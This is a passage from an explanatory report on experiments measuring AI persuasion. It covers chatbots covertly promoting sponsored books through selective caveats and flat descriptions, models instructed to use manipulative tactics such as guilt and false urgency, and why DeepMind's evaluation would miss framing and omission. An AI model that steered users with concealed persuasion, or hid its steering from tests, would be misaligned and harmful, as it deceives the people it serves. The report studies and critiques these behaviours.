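Telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34.4 points. If the instruction put nobody off the sponsored book, the chatbot persuaded almost half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else.

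The chatbot tried to persuade shoppers mainly through the short descriptions under the five books, which is quite unlike the political debates in other chatbot experiments. It didn't disclose which book it was promoting, so shoppers who saw it describe a book enthusiastically couldn't tell that it would have done the same for any other sponsored book. The experiment therefore compares position with slanted wording at least as much as with open argument.

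### What the chatbots did

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' techniques into 11 types and used three other AI models to check for them in all 1,207 conversations that involved persuasion. The models' labels agreed well with two researchers' labels on a sample of descriptions.

Under chat persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and almost never for the others. They were also much more likely to connect the sponsored book to the person's stated tastes (a gap of 65 percentage points). They more often added caveats to the other books (a gap of 55 points) or gave them flat, minimal descriptions (42 points). They wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books. They seldom made claims that the catalogue contradicted, and such claims were only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

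The shopping chatbots relied less on evidence than the political ones did. Their wording for sponsored books was slightly less analytical than for other books, according to software that scores writing style. Novels may offer fewer useful facts than policies do, and these chatbots were not told to use facts.

People chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot added more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. Compared with equal treatment, putting caveats on every book except the sponsored one was associated with a rise of about 21 points in sponsored choices. Connecting only the sponsored book to the person's tastes was associated with a rise of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by making the alternatives look worse than by promoting the sponsored book.

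That is plausible but not well established. Nearly every sponsored book received strong praise, so we can't tell from the data how many people would have chosen one without the praise. The estimates for caveats and personal appeals also have overlapping confidence intervals. The chatbots chose their own techniques, perhaps in response to what people wrote. They might have steered shoppers with vague tastes more, and those shoppers might also have been easier to steer.

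### Concealed persuasion as a test of framing

Of the five conditions, concealed persuasion is the closest to an assistant that steers people by framing. The chatbot answered the request and showed five relevant books, but it described the sponsored one more warmly and raised more reservations about the others. The bias lay in which books got reservations, and each reservation could still be true, since almost any book is too slow or too dark for some readers.

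Concealed persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 13.8 percentage points over chat placement, after adjusting for the paper's many comparisons (interval 4.9 to 22.8). This was about twice the 6.8-point effect of placement alone. But both estimates are imprecise, and a rough 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −3 to 17 points. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that concealed persuasion has more influence than placement, though it clearly shows that unrestrained persuasion does.

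Concealed persuasion may also work much better with some models than with others. With Gemini 3 Pro, 50.6% of people chose a sponsored book under concealed persuasion, compared with 21.0% under chat placement. The figures were 28.7% and 25.9% with DeepSeek v3.2, and 33.3% and 28.7% with GPT-5.2. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models and suggest that current frontier models share the ability to persuade shoppers. This fits the results for unrestrained persuasion, where at least 47.6% of people chose a sponsored book with every model. But only about 80 shoppers per model were in the concealed persuasion condition, too few to show that the models were equally good at it.

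When the chatbots hid their attempt to persuade, its effect halved, from 41.2 points above chance to 20.7. They toned down most of their techniques. The gap in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions almost disappeared. In a statistical analysis, the 11 techniques account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points lost. Adding measures of length and style accounts for nearly all of the loss. Part of the drop came from the instructions, which told the chatbots to describe all the books at similar length to avoid raising suspicion. This rule limited one of the techniques most closely linked to sponsored choices, so the drop might be different under another rule.

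### Why position is hard to notice

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, so a low average can mean that few people noticed bias or that those who did named the wrong books.

| Condition | Said they noticed bias | Share of named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% |
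| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% |

About one person in nine reported bias under either kind of placement, but the books they named were sponsored not much more often than the 20% expected from guessing. They may have been suspicious of shopping sites in general rather than aware of the ranking. Slanted wording leaves traces that a shopper can read, but paid placement is harder to spot. Some book has to come first, and she can't see whether it came first because it matched her request or because someone paid.

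People did not report bias reliably more often under concealed persuasion than under placement. Those who did report it under concealed persuasion mostly named the right books, so a small group had probably noticed the chatbot's persuasion.

Only 22.3% of people reported any bias under unrestrained persuasion, although it raised sponsored choices to 41.2 points above chance. Even if all of them had been swayed, at least 19 in every 100 shoppers must have chosen a sponsored book because of the promotion without reporting bias. For concealed persuasion, the same calculation gives at least 6 in 100. Placement was the hardest to notice, but it changed very few choices, so it had little hidden influence.

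The figure for labelled persuasion may understate how many people noticed the labels. Salvi and colleagues report that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted products despite the warning and labels. But the survey asked whether people had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, and only those who said yes went on to name books. Someone who saw every label but thought the recommendations were fair would have answered no and scored zero. The researchers suspect that participants didn't connect the labels with bias.

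People's reports of what they noticed are unreliable in general. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the control group said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI, although the researchers had shown them none.

### "Sponsored" labels and other defences

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The 5.7-point difference is not statistically significant, but the data don't show that labels are useless. The interval for the difference, before correction for multiple comparisons, runs from a 12.6-point reduction to a 1.1-point increase.

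The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one because the researchers tested chat persuasion in January 2026 and labelled persuasion in February, with different participants. They recruited both groups in the same way, so large differences between the groups are unlikely, but a difference of a few points in the results could come from the samples.

Labels on biased search results had a much larger effect in the experiments by Epstein and colleagues, but those labels also directed readers to pages from the other side. The bookshop label disclosed that someone had paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot had also talked down the other four. The chatbots treated the books as unequally as before, and a few presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

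Warnings about slanted writing assistants also failed, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 2,610 people. When labels warned that a chatbot tended to flatter its users, people trusted it slightly less (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations), but the labels did not reduce its influence. A plain notice that it was an AI didn't even lower trust.

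In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cards that disclosed a political chatbot's instructions did make it less persuasive. Almost everyone in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, so an AI label added nothing, but the instructions on the card were new to them. A comparable card in the bookshop would have disclosed that the chatbot was instructed to make one book in five sound better than the rest. No experiment described here has tested a card like that on shoppers.

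A shopper might also be able to change what the chatbot writes. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that users can add when a model has instructions to favour a sponsor. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table gives every option the same columns, so a model has less room to praise one and describe the others flatly. The test didn't measure what people chose, and users have to suspect a problem before they think to ask.

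### How far the result reaches

Choosing a novel is different from believing something, because there is no fact about which novel a person ought to read, and someone who takes a recommendation may simply be saving time. The closest thing to a belief in this experiment was people's confidence that their book suited them. The chatbots changed which book people took but did not raise that confidence, which averaged about 3.8 out of 5 in every condition.

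Salvi and colleagues see signs of "genuine conviction" because people who had been persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. This suggests that they didn't think their choices were worse. But in every condition, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so most of them can't have cared much which book they got. Rankings and defaults both seem to have the most influence on people with weak preferences, and the same is probably true of a chatbot's recommendations.

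The debriefing results are another reason to be cautious in drawing conclusions about conviction. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after chat persuasion, 26 (about 17%) gave it up once they learned about the sponsorship. After search placement, 10 of about 133 (8%) did so. People who had seen the labels all along gave up their books about as often as those who hadn't, so the debriefing must have affected them in a way the labels had not. The debriefing also described the experiment as research on manipulation by AI, which could put someone off a book they liked. The drop after chat persuasion was only 2 points larger than the drop after chat placement, a difference that chance could explain.

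Participants also weren't spending their own money. In a separate experiment described by ProMarket, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. That suggests the influence doesn't disappear when prices matter, but an experiment with $7 books is weak evidence of how AI would affect someone's choice of mortgage or vote.

The placement in this experiment was also mild. The sponsored book was no more relevant than the others. Biased search rankings seem to work mainly by keeping people from reading the other side, but shoppers here could look through all five of the chatbot's books in a few seconds. A fairer comparison would have included a search page that filled the first screen with sponsored books.

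The sponsored book was usually first in the row when the chatbot promoted it, so persuasion added 34.4 points for a book that already had the best position. The experiment can't show how well persuasion would work for a book in fourth place, where some people might never read the description. Testing that would require a condition in which the chatbot promoted a book without moving it.

The chatbots were following instructions, so the experiment measures how well models can steer shoppers, not how often they would do it unprompted. The instructions for unlabelled persuasion also told them that participants had agreed to be deceived. Models may need less encouragement. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 frontier models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative after only mild encouragement from the operator.

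### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October 21, it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualized revenue from the ads had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Google has shown ads in its AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025.

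OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads appear only on its free and cheapest paid plans, are labeled "sponsored" and are separate from the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and doesn't show them near sensitive topics such as health and politics. It also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its standard advertisements resemble labelled placement, which the Princeton experiment didn't test. The experiment found small effects from unlabelled placement, but it sponsored books at random, whereas OpenAI can match advertisements to a person's interests. *LLMAdBench*, a 2026 collection of tests for advertising in AI answers, suggests that an advertisement inside an answer may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. This might tempt companies to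 blur the separation between advertisements and answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that comes closer to labelled persuasion. Someone who clicks on an advertisement can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that OpenAI marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. A person who clicks on a shoe company's advertisement knows whose chatbot she is talking to, so she may be more sceptical than the participants in the bookshop, who met a general shopping assistant that favoured some books. But she has also already shown an interest in the shoes.

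Concealed persuasion would break OpenAI's stated rules, and the experiment gives no evidence that any company practises it. But customers would struggle to detect it, since fewer than one in six people reported any bias when the chatbots were trying to hide their persuasion. Salvi and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors inspect the instructions companies give their shopping assistants, and that companies separate the system that recommends products from the one that earns money by promoting them.

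## The cases on a common footing

The experiments described so far measured votes, opinions, feelings and purchases, after exposures ranging from a minute or two on one page to six months of a changed feed. The table puts the main ones side by side. It also includes a chatbot experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), in which a chatbot argued to Americans that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Participants gave their views immediately afterwards and again five weeks later.

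In the table, "of 100" means points on a 0 to 100 scale, and a dash marks a cell with no usable figure. The values of d for search rankings and books come from the percentages, as in the congestion charge example.

| Influence and source | Outcome | Compared with | Exposure | Reported effect | Converted effect | Persistence | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search order, unfamiliar candidates: Epstein and Robertson | Vote choice | Same people before the search | One search | VMP 37.1% | 18.6 pp, d 0.39 | — | 8.6% noticed bias |
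| Search order, familiar candidates: Epstein and Robertson | Vote choice | Same people before the search | One search | VMP 10.6% | 3.6 pp, d 0.07 | — | 0.5% noticed bias |
| AI summary: Xu and colleagues | Attitude | Same page, no summary | One page | About 0.4 on a six-point scale | 8 of 100, d 0.26 | — | — |
| X's algorithm on: Gauthier and colleagues | Views on policy and news | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations | d 0.12 | — | — |
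| Fewer hostile posts on X: Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards other party | Unaltered feed | 7 days | 2.1 points | 2.1 of 100 | — | 74% noticed no effect |
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook: Nyhan and colleagues | Eight attitude measures | Unaltered feed | 3 months | None detected | d below 0.12 | — | — |
| Writing suggestions, social media: Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion | Writing alone | One short reply | 45% vs 35% | 10 pp, d 0.22 | — | 10–30% called them unbalanced or unreasonable |
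| Writing suggestions, testing: Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinion | Writing alone | One short essay | Nearly 0.5 on a five-point scale | Up to 12.5 of 100, d about 0.4 | — | About 75% called them balanced |
| Defaults: Jachimowicz and colleagues | Choice | Opposite default | One decision | 27 pp, d 0.68 | About 14 pp for each default | — | — |
| Chatbot, British policies: Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Agreement | No persuasive chat | 9 minutes | 9.4 points | 9.4 of 100 | 36–42% after a month | — |
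| Chatbot using facts: Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Agreement | Chat on a neutral topic | 14 minutes | About 13 points | 13 of 100 | 14% after about 10 months | — |
| Chatbot, immigration: Chen and colleagues | Policy support | Unrelated video | About 5 turns | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 9 of 100 | 57% after 5 weeks | — |
| Book placed first in search: Salvi and colleagues | Choice | 20% expected by chance | One choice | 2.4 pp | d 0.06 | — | 11.7% reported bias |
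| Book placed first in chat: Salvi and colleagues | Choice | 20% expected by chance | One choice | 6.8 pp | d 0.16 | — | 10.7% reported bias |
| Chatbot promotes a book: Salvi and colleagues | Choice | 20% expected by chance | One choice | 41.2 pp | d 0.92 | — | 22.3% reported bias |

The chatbot that promoted a book has the largest d in the table, about four times that of the first writing assistant. But this d measures which novel people picked, and most of them then preferred a dollar to the novel, so it doesn't show that chatbots change beliefs four times as much. Comparisons within one experiment are much safer than comparisons between experiments.

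The persistence column is almost empty except for the chatbots. Epstein's group did no follow-up in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, its study of the order of YouTube videos, and acknowledges that the shifts might be as fleeting as the content.

### Two conversions worked through

The writing assistant that favoured standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Converting half a point takes three steps:

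1. The answers run from 1 to 5, so the range is 5 − 1 = 4 points.
2. Half a point is 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 of the range.
3. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is 12.5 points.

Dividing by five is an easy mistake and gives 10, but five answers have only four steps between them.

The conversion treats all steps on the scale as equal, although moving from "neutral" to "agree" may take more persuasion than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". The value of d also depends on the spread of answers. A half-point shift would be a d of 0.56 if the standard deviation were 0.9 points, and 0.33 if it were 1.5.

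In the chatbot experiment on immigration, the size and persistence of the effect can depend heavily on the choice of unit. Chen and colleagues averaged three questions into an index, which rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100. The share of participants who supported in-state tuition rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the index was still up by 0.206 points and the share by about 5 percentage points, so 57% of the effect had lasted on the index and about 40% on the share. The index covers two extra questions, which may explain some of the difference, but the share also doesn't capture anyone who moved without becoming a supporter.

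Turning vote manipulation power (VMP) into percentage points requires the favoured candidate's starting share:

percentage points = VMP × starting share.

In the American online experiment, the starting share was 50.1%, so a VMP of 37.1% is 0.371 × 50.1 = 18.6 percentage points. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes undecided voters who start split 50/50, so halving the VMP gives the change in points. Halving doesn't work when there are more than two candidates. In India, the favoured candidates started with an average of 33.9%, so a VMP of 10.6% is 3.6 points, while halving it would give 5.3. A low starting share also allows a much larger VMP. A candidate who starts at 50% can at most double their support, which is a VMP of 100%, but for one who starts at 20% the maximum is 400%.

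### Where the cases agree

Weakly held views usually move more. Search rankings and chatbots both had smaller effects when people already knew the candidates well.

In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Many of these opponents may not have had a firm view of the policy. They also had more room to move than people who already agreed with it, since someone who rates her agreement at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

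Most people also don't report noticing an influence, although researchers asked about it in different ways. People can see which side a chatbot takes when it argues openly, but knowing that it is a machine doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues' chatbot introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a person. The two versions were equally persuasive at first (a difference of 0.00 scale points) and nearly so five weeks later (0.02).

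What people read usually matters more than where it appears. In Xu and colleagues' AI summary experiment, adding a one-sided summary shifted attitudes more than moving it to the top of the page did. The move also had no detectable effect on how useful people found the summary or how much they trusted it. That counts against the idea that people take the top position as a sign of quality.

Position matters much more when it determines what people read, as it probably did in the search experiments but not in the bookshop.

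### Where the cases differ

In the writing experiment, completions moved opinions more than a list of the same assistant's arguments did. In the bookshop experiment, persuasion had a much larger effect than placement. The writing experiment kept the arguments similar and changed how people received them, while the bookshop experiment used neutral book descriptions in one condition and slanted ones in another. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the more influential version in both experiments showed people slanted wording while they were deciding what to write or buy. Timing may therefore matter as much as whether an interface argues openly, but no experiment described here has varied the two separately.

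The comparison between chatbots and campaign advertising has changed within about a year. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with 30- to 60-second advertisements on three issues. The chatbot and the advertisements won over almost the same share of people, and the advertisements moved average agreement slightly further. By August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer chatbots clearly beat an advertisement on immigration.

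Better models are only one possible reason for the gain. The chatbots in the first comparison were told to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions, and typically wrote about 280 words per conversation. The newer ones were told simply to persuade or to use information, and wrote about 610. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, the extra length could account for much of the gain.

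Turning on X's algorithmic feed shifted views on current issues, but the feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes.

### From one exposure to total influence

An experiment pays or instructs people to look at something. Outside it, they have to come across the material first. Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance. A rough estimate of total influence has to include both steps, as well as how much of the effect lasts:

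total influence = people reached × exposures per person × effect of one exposure × share that lasts.

This formula gives a number of people if the effect is in percentage points, written as a fraction. It won't work with a VMP or a standardised effect.

In an invented example, search results in the resident's city favour the congestion charge and reach 400,000 people, who each search twice. One search raises support by half a percentage point, and a fifth of that remains when the consultation closes. A campaign also offers a chatbot, but only 3,000 people try it. It raises their support by 13 percentage points, and 40% of that remains at the close. In another version, a popular AI assistant has the same slant as the campaign's chatbot, and 60,000 people ask it about the charge.

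| Influence | People reached | Exposures each | Effect of one exposure | Share that lasts | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | 400,000 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 800 |
| Campaign chatbot | 3,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 156 |
| Popular assistant | 60,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3,120 |

The ranking gains five times as many supporters as the campaign chatbot, although one conversation has 26 times the effect of one search. The popular assistant gains almost four times as many as the ranking. A chatbot this persuasive would gain more supporters than the ranking once it reached about 15,400 people.

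The ranking's lead over the campaign chatbot also depends on how much of its effect lasts. If only 2% of the effect remained instead of 20%, the ranking would gain 80 supporters, about half as many as the campaign chatbot. None of the ranking experiments measured this share, so it is the least certain number in the calculation.

### Published estimates of reach and effect

Jennifer Allen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. They measured how 130 headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links on Facebook's 233 million American users in early 2021.

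Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view but had only 8.7 million views, or about 0.04 per user. Posts with false claims lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points, so multiplying gives a loss of about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous had hundreds of millions of views and lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw one of them, a *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. These estimated effects are predictions that assume a headline has the same effect on someone scrolling through Facebook as on someone taking a survey.

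*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this pattern is general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Persuasiveness may vary more between kinds of influence than between messages. In the bookshop, the chatbot's effect was about 17 times that of search placement, so it could have the same total effect while reaching considerably fewer people.

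Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to win over one voter with an advertisement or a chatbot. Their first experiment had found the same lasting effect for a three-minute video and a chatbot, about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The calculation for advertising has three steps:

1. People in the experiment had to watch the video, so its effect would be smaller in ordinary life. Twelve experts gave estimates of how much would remain, from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest figure, which leaves 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points.
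2. An online video advertisement cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 campaign, or $0.05 per view.
3. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

For the chatbot, they recruited people through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and also priced recruitment through a survey panel. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68. At 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation, that is $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

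That conclusion depends on discounting the advertisement's effect by 99% and not discounting the chatbot's at all. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept 14%, it would cost between about $340 and $530. The chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps all of its effect and the advertisement keeps less than about 2%. Discounting the advertisement somewhat more is reasonable, because a person who types replies is paying attention and a viewer may look away. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited through Meta engaged less than the survey participants did.

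The chatbot's main weakness was its limited reach. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 to talk to it, 73 sent at least two messages. With about 110,000 active American users, the survey panel could yield about 5,500 persuaded voters, compared with 21,000 from a month of YouTube advertising. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than ordinary campaigning.

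Newer models are more persuasive, but it would matter more if the company behind a popular assistant did the persuading instead of a campaign. The company wouldn't have to pay to get people into a conversation, as a campaign does, because people already use its assistant. If such an assistant favoured one side, it could combine the reach of a search engine with the effect of a conversation, although most of its conversations aren't about politics.

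### Whether small effects add up

Multiplying an effect by the number of exposures assumes that each exposure adds as much as the last. The psychologist Robert Abelson argued in 1985 that an effect too small to matter on one occasion can become large over many. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* uses a statistical example to show how restrictive his assumptions were. Small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect, even if people never get used to the influence, and can make it smaller than the effect on a single occasion. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari asks researchers who say that a small effect matters to give reasons that others can check.

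Fading alone can limit how far an effect builds up. Suppose someone has one conversation a month that moves her 9.4 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. After the second conversation, she has moved 9.4 + 3.8 = 13.2 points, and after the third 14.7. The total levels off at 9.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 15.7 points, less than twice the effect of one conversation, and fades if she stops having them.

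In the feed experiments, six months of altered feeds had no more effect than one week. This suggests that the effect reaches a limit rather than growing steadily, but only weakly, because the experiments tested different people and different changes.

Epstein's group found larger shifts with repetition. In earlier work that Epstein, Newland and Tang summarise, one biased answer from a simulated Alexa produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 43.8%, and six produced a VMP of 65.8%. The share of people who suspected bias also rose, from 4.9% to 40.7%, so repetition can make the bias easier to notice.

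The gains from repetition shrank in their search experiment and in their Twitter simulation, where the VMP rose from 49.7% to 61.8% and then 69.1%. This was partly because each exposure left fewer people to win over, but the tweets also became less effective on those who remained. From an even split, the first set of tweets won over about half of the other candidate's supporters, the second about 24% of the remainder and the third about 19%. Their later Alexa experiment shows no such decline, with corresponding shares of 72%, 68% and 84%.

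Repeated messages can also push people in opposite directions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to read over time and became more likely to support action. Those who viewed it unfavourably found them harder and more tiring to read, and became less likely to support action. If the two groups were the same size and moved equally far, average support would stay the same even though many people's opinions had changed.

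For chatbots, there is less evidence on repeated conversations than on how long effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgments were still shifted about two weeks after short conversations, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) has data from 770 adults in Italy who had four rounds of conversations with AI, with persuasion measured for each session. To find out whether the effects build up, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations and ask for their views on the same date, some time after the last one.

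## What current manipulation tests measure and what they miss

AI companies and independent researchers test language models for manipulation, mostly by examining what a model says when it tries to change someone's mind. An assistant that steers people by what it lists first, leaves out or preselects could pass most of these tests. The largest of these tests is the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which expands on the manipulation results Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model.

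### Google DeepMind's evaluation

The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants gave their view of a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

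Each participant then joined one of three groups at random:

- *Cards*: the control group turned over cards with arguments, analysts' opinions or reviews that favoured one side.
- *Covert goal*: people exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. Its instructions were to win them over to one side, but not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- *Covert goal with manipulation*: the model's instructions also told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

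Afterwards, participants stated their view again and had a chance to act on it. For example, they could agree to sign a petition, or give up part of their bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that at the time.

People counted as switching if their answer crossed the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale towards the side the cards or chatbot favoured. Those who started at the midpoint or already leaned that way counted as having a stronger belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

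| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: stronger belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
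| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: stronger belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy, and especially in finance, the chatbot changed more beliefs than the cards. In health, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards unless it was instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model dull and repetitive on health topics. They also found that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the cards in the other domains.

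Beliefs and actions did not always change together. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants in policy and health, but they were more likely to sign up for something or give up money.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

The researchers also used a second language model to check each response in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against another group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when the tested model had only a covert goal.

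The two policy groups changed their beliefs by similar amounts despite this large gap in tactics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict their success, and that researchers should measure the two separately. That advice is sound, but the evidence for a weak link is limited. The difference in switching was about 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −2.5 to 9.5), so the extra manipulation may have had no effect or a fairly large one.

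The instructions to manipulate did raise the share of people with stronger beliefs in finance, from 42% to 49%, and the share who switched in health, from 41% to 55%. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations because they had checked the judging model only on policy. More frequent manipulation may explain these increases, but the data can't confirm it.

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it turned them against another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. The chatbot chose when to use each tactic, so it may have tried fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

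The counts are uncertain. The judging model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. In a small sample of difficult cases, experts agreed slightly more with the judging model than with ordinary raters, but their agreement with both was low.

### Why the evaluation would miss framing

All eight tactics are things a chatbot says, so a count of them would miss rankings, omitted drawbacks and pre-ticked boxes. It would also miss a shopping assistant that adds honest reservations about every book except the sponsored one, though this kind of concealed persuasion seems to change what people pick.

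Google DeepMind's researchers knew about these methods. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, had listed several under "alteration of choice environment":

- *anchoring*, where the first figure or suggestion affects later judgments
- *defaults*
- *decoys*, which are options that make another option look better
- *reference-point framing*, such as describing the same result as a gain or a loss
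- *cherry-picking*, which means leaving out relevant information

They rated the risk of harm from this group as intermediate, above personalisation and below deception. The 2026 evaluation drew its eight tactics from the same taxonomy but none from this group, and it defines nudging as distinct from manipulation.

The evaluation could also miss framing because of what its control group saw. The policy cards looked like summaries of opinions from top Google results, but all six took the same side, which makes them an example of cherry-picking. An assistant that gave people only those six points would probably change about as many minds as the cards did, so the evaluation would show no effect.

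In the policy experiments, 31% of people switched after reading the cards. If 20% (an invented figure) would have switched after reading a balanced set, the one-sided selection would have raised switching by 11 points, and the evaluation would count that effect as zero. The health cards may have had a larger effect, since 46% switched after reading them. Without a group that saw both sides, we can't tell how many of these people the selection swayed.

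In both chatbot groups, the model also had a covert goal, so the human experiments don't show how it behaves when someone simply asks for help. Akbulut and colleagues tested that only in simulated conversations, with another model playing the participant. When the model was told to help the participant reach a decision, 1.9% of its responses contained one of the eight tactics, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The 1.9% figure is reassuring about guilt trips and scaremongering, but it doesn't measure the effect of what the model lists first or leaves out.

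Participants rated how "balanced and objective" the chatbot was, which gives some idea of what they noticed. The policy chatbot scored 3.7 out of 5 when given a covert goal and 3.5 when instructed to manipulate. Both scores are above the midpoint, although the chatbot had argued for one side in every conversation. The questionnaire had no question about which side it had favoured.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

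Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. They used human participants because manipulation depends on how a person responds, which a simulated user may not reproduce. They counted tactics because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release, and because trying to manipulate someone can wrong her even if the attempt fails. Independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped them choose the eight tactics that most threaten people's ability to deliberate.

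King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the team told the model to manipulate people because it wanted to simulate misuse. Testing the most aggressive tactics and using a one-sided control both make sense for that purpose.

Counting only tactics that appear in the text is also more practical, because a judge model can check a single response for a guilt trip. To detect an omission, it would also need information about what the assistant could have mentioned. A model that has trouble identifying borderline appeals to guilt would probably be even less reliable at detecting omissions.

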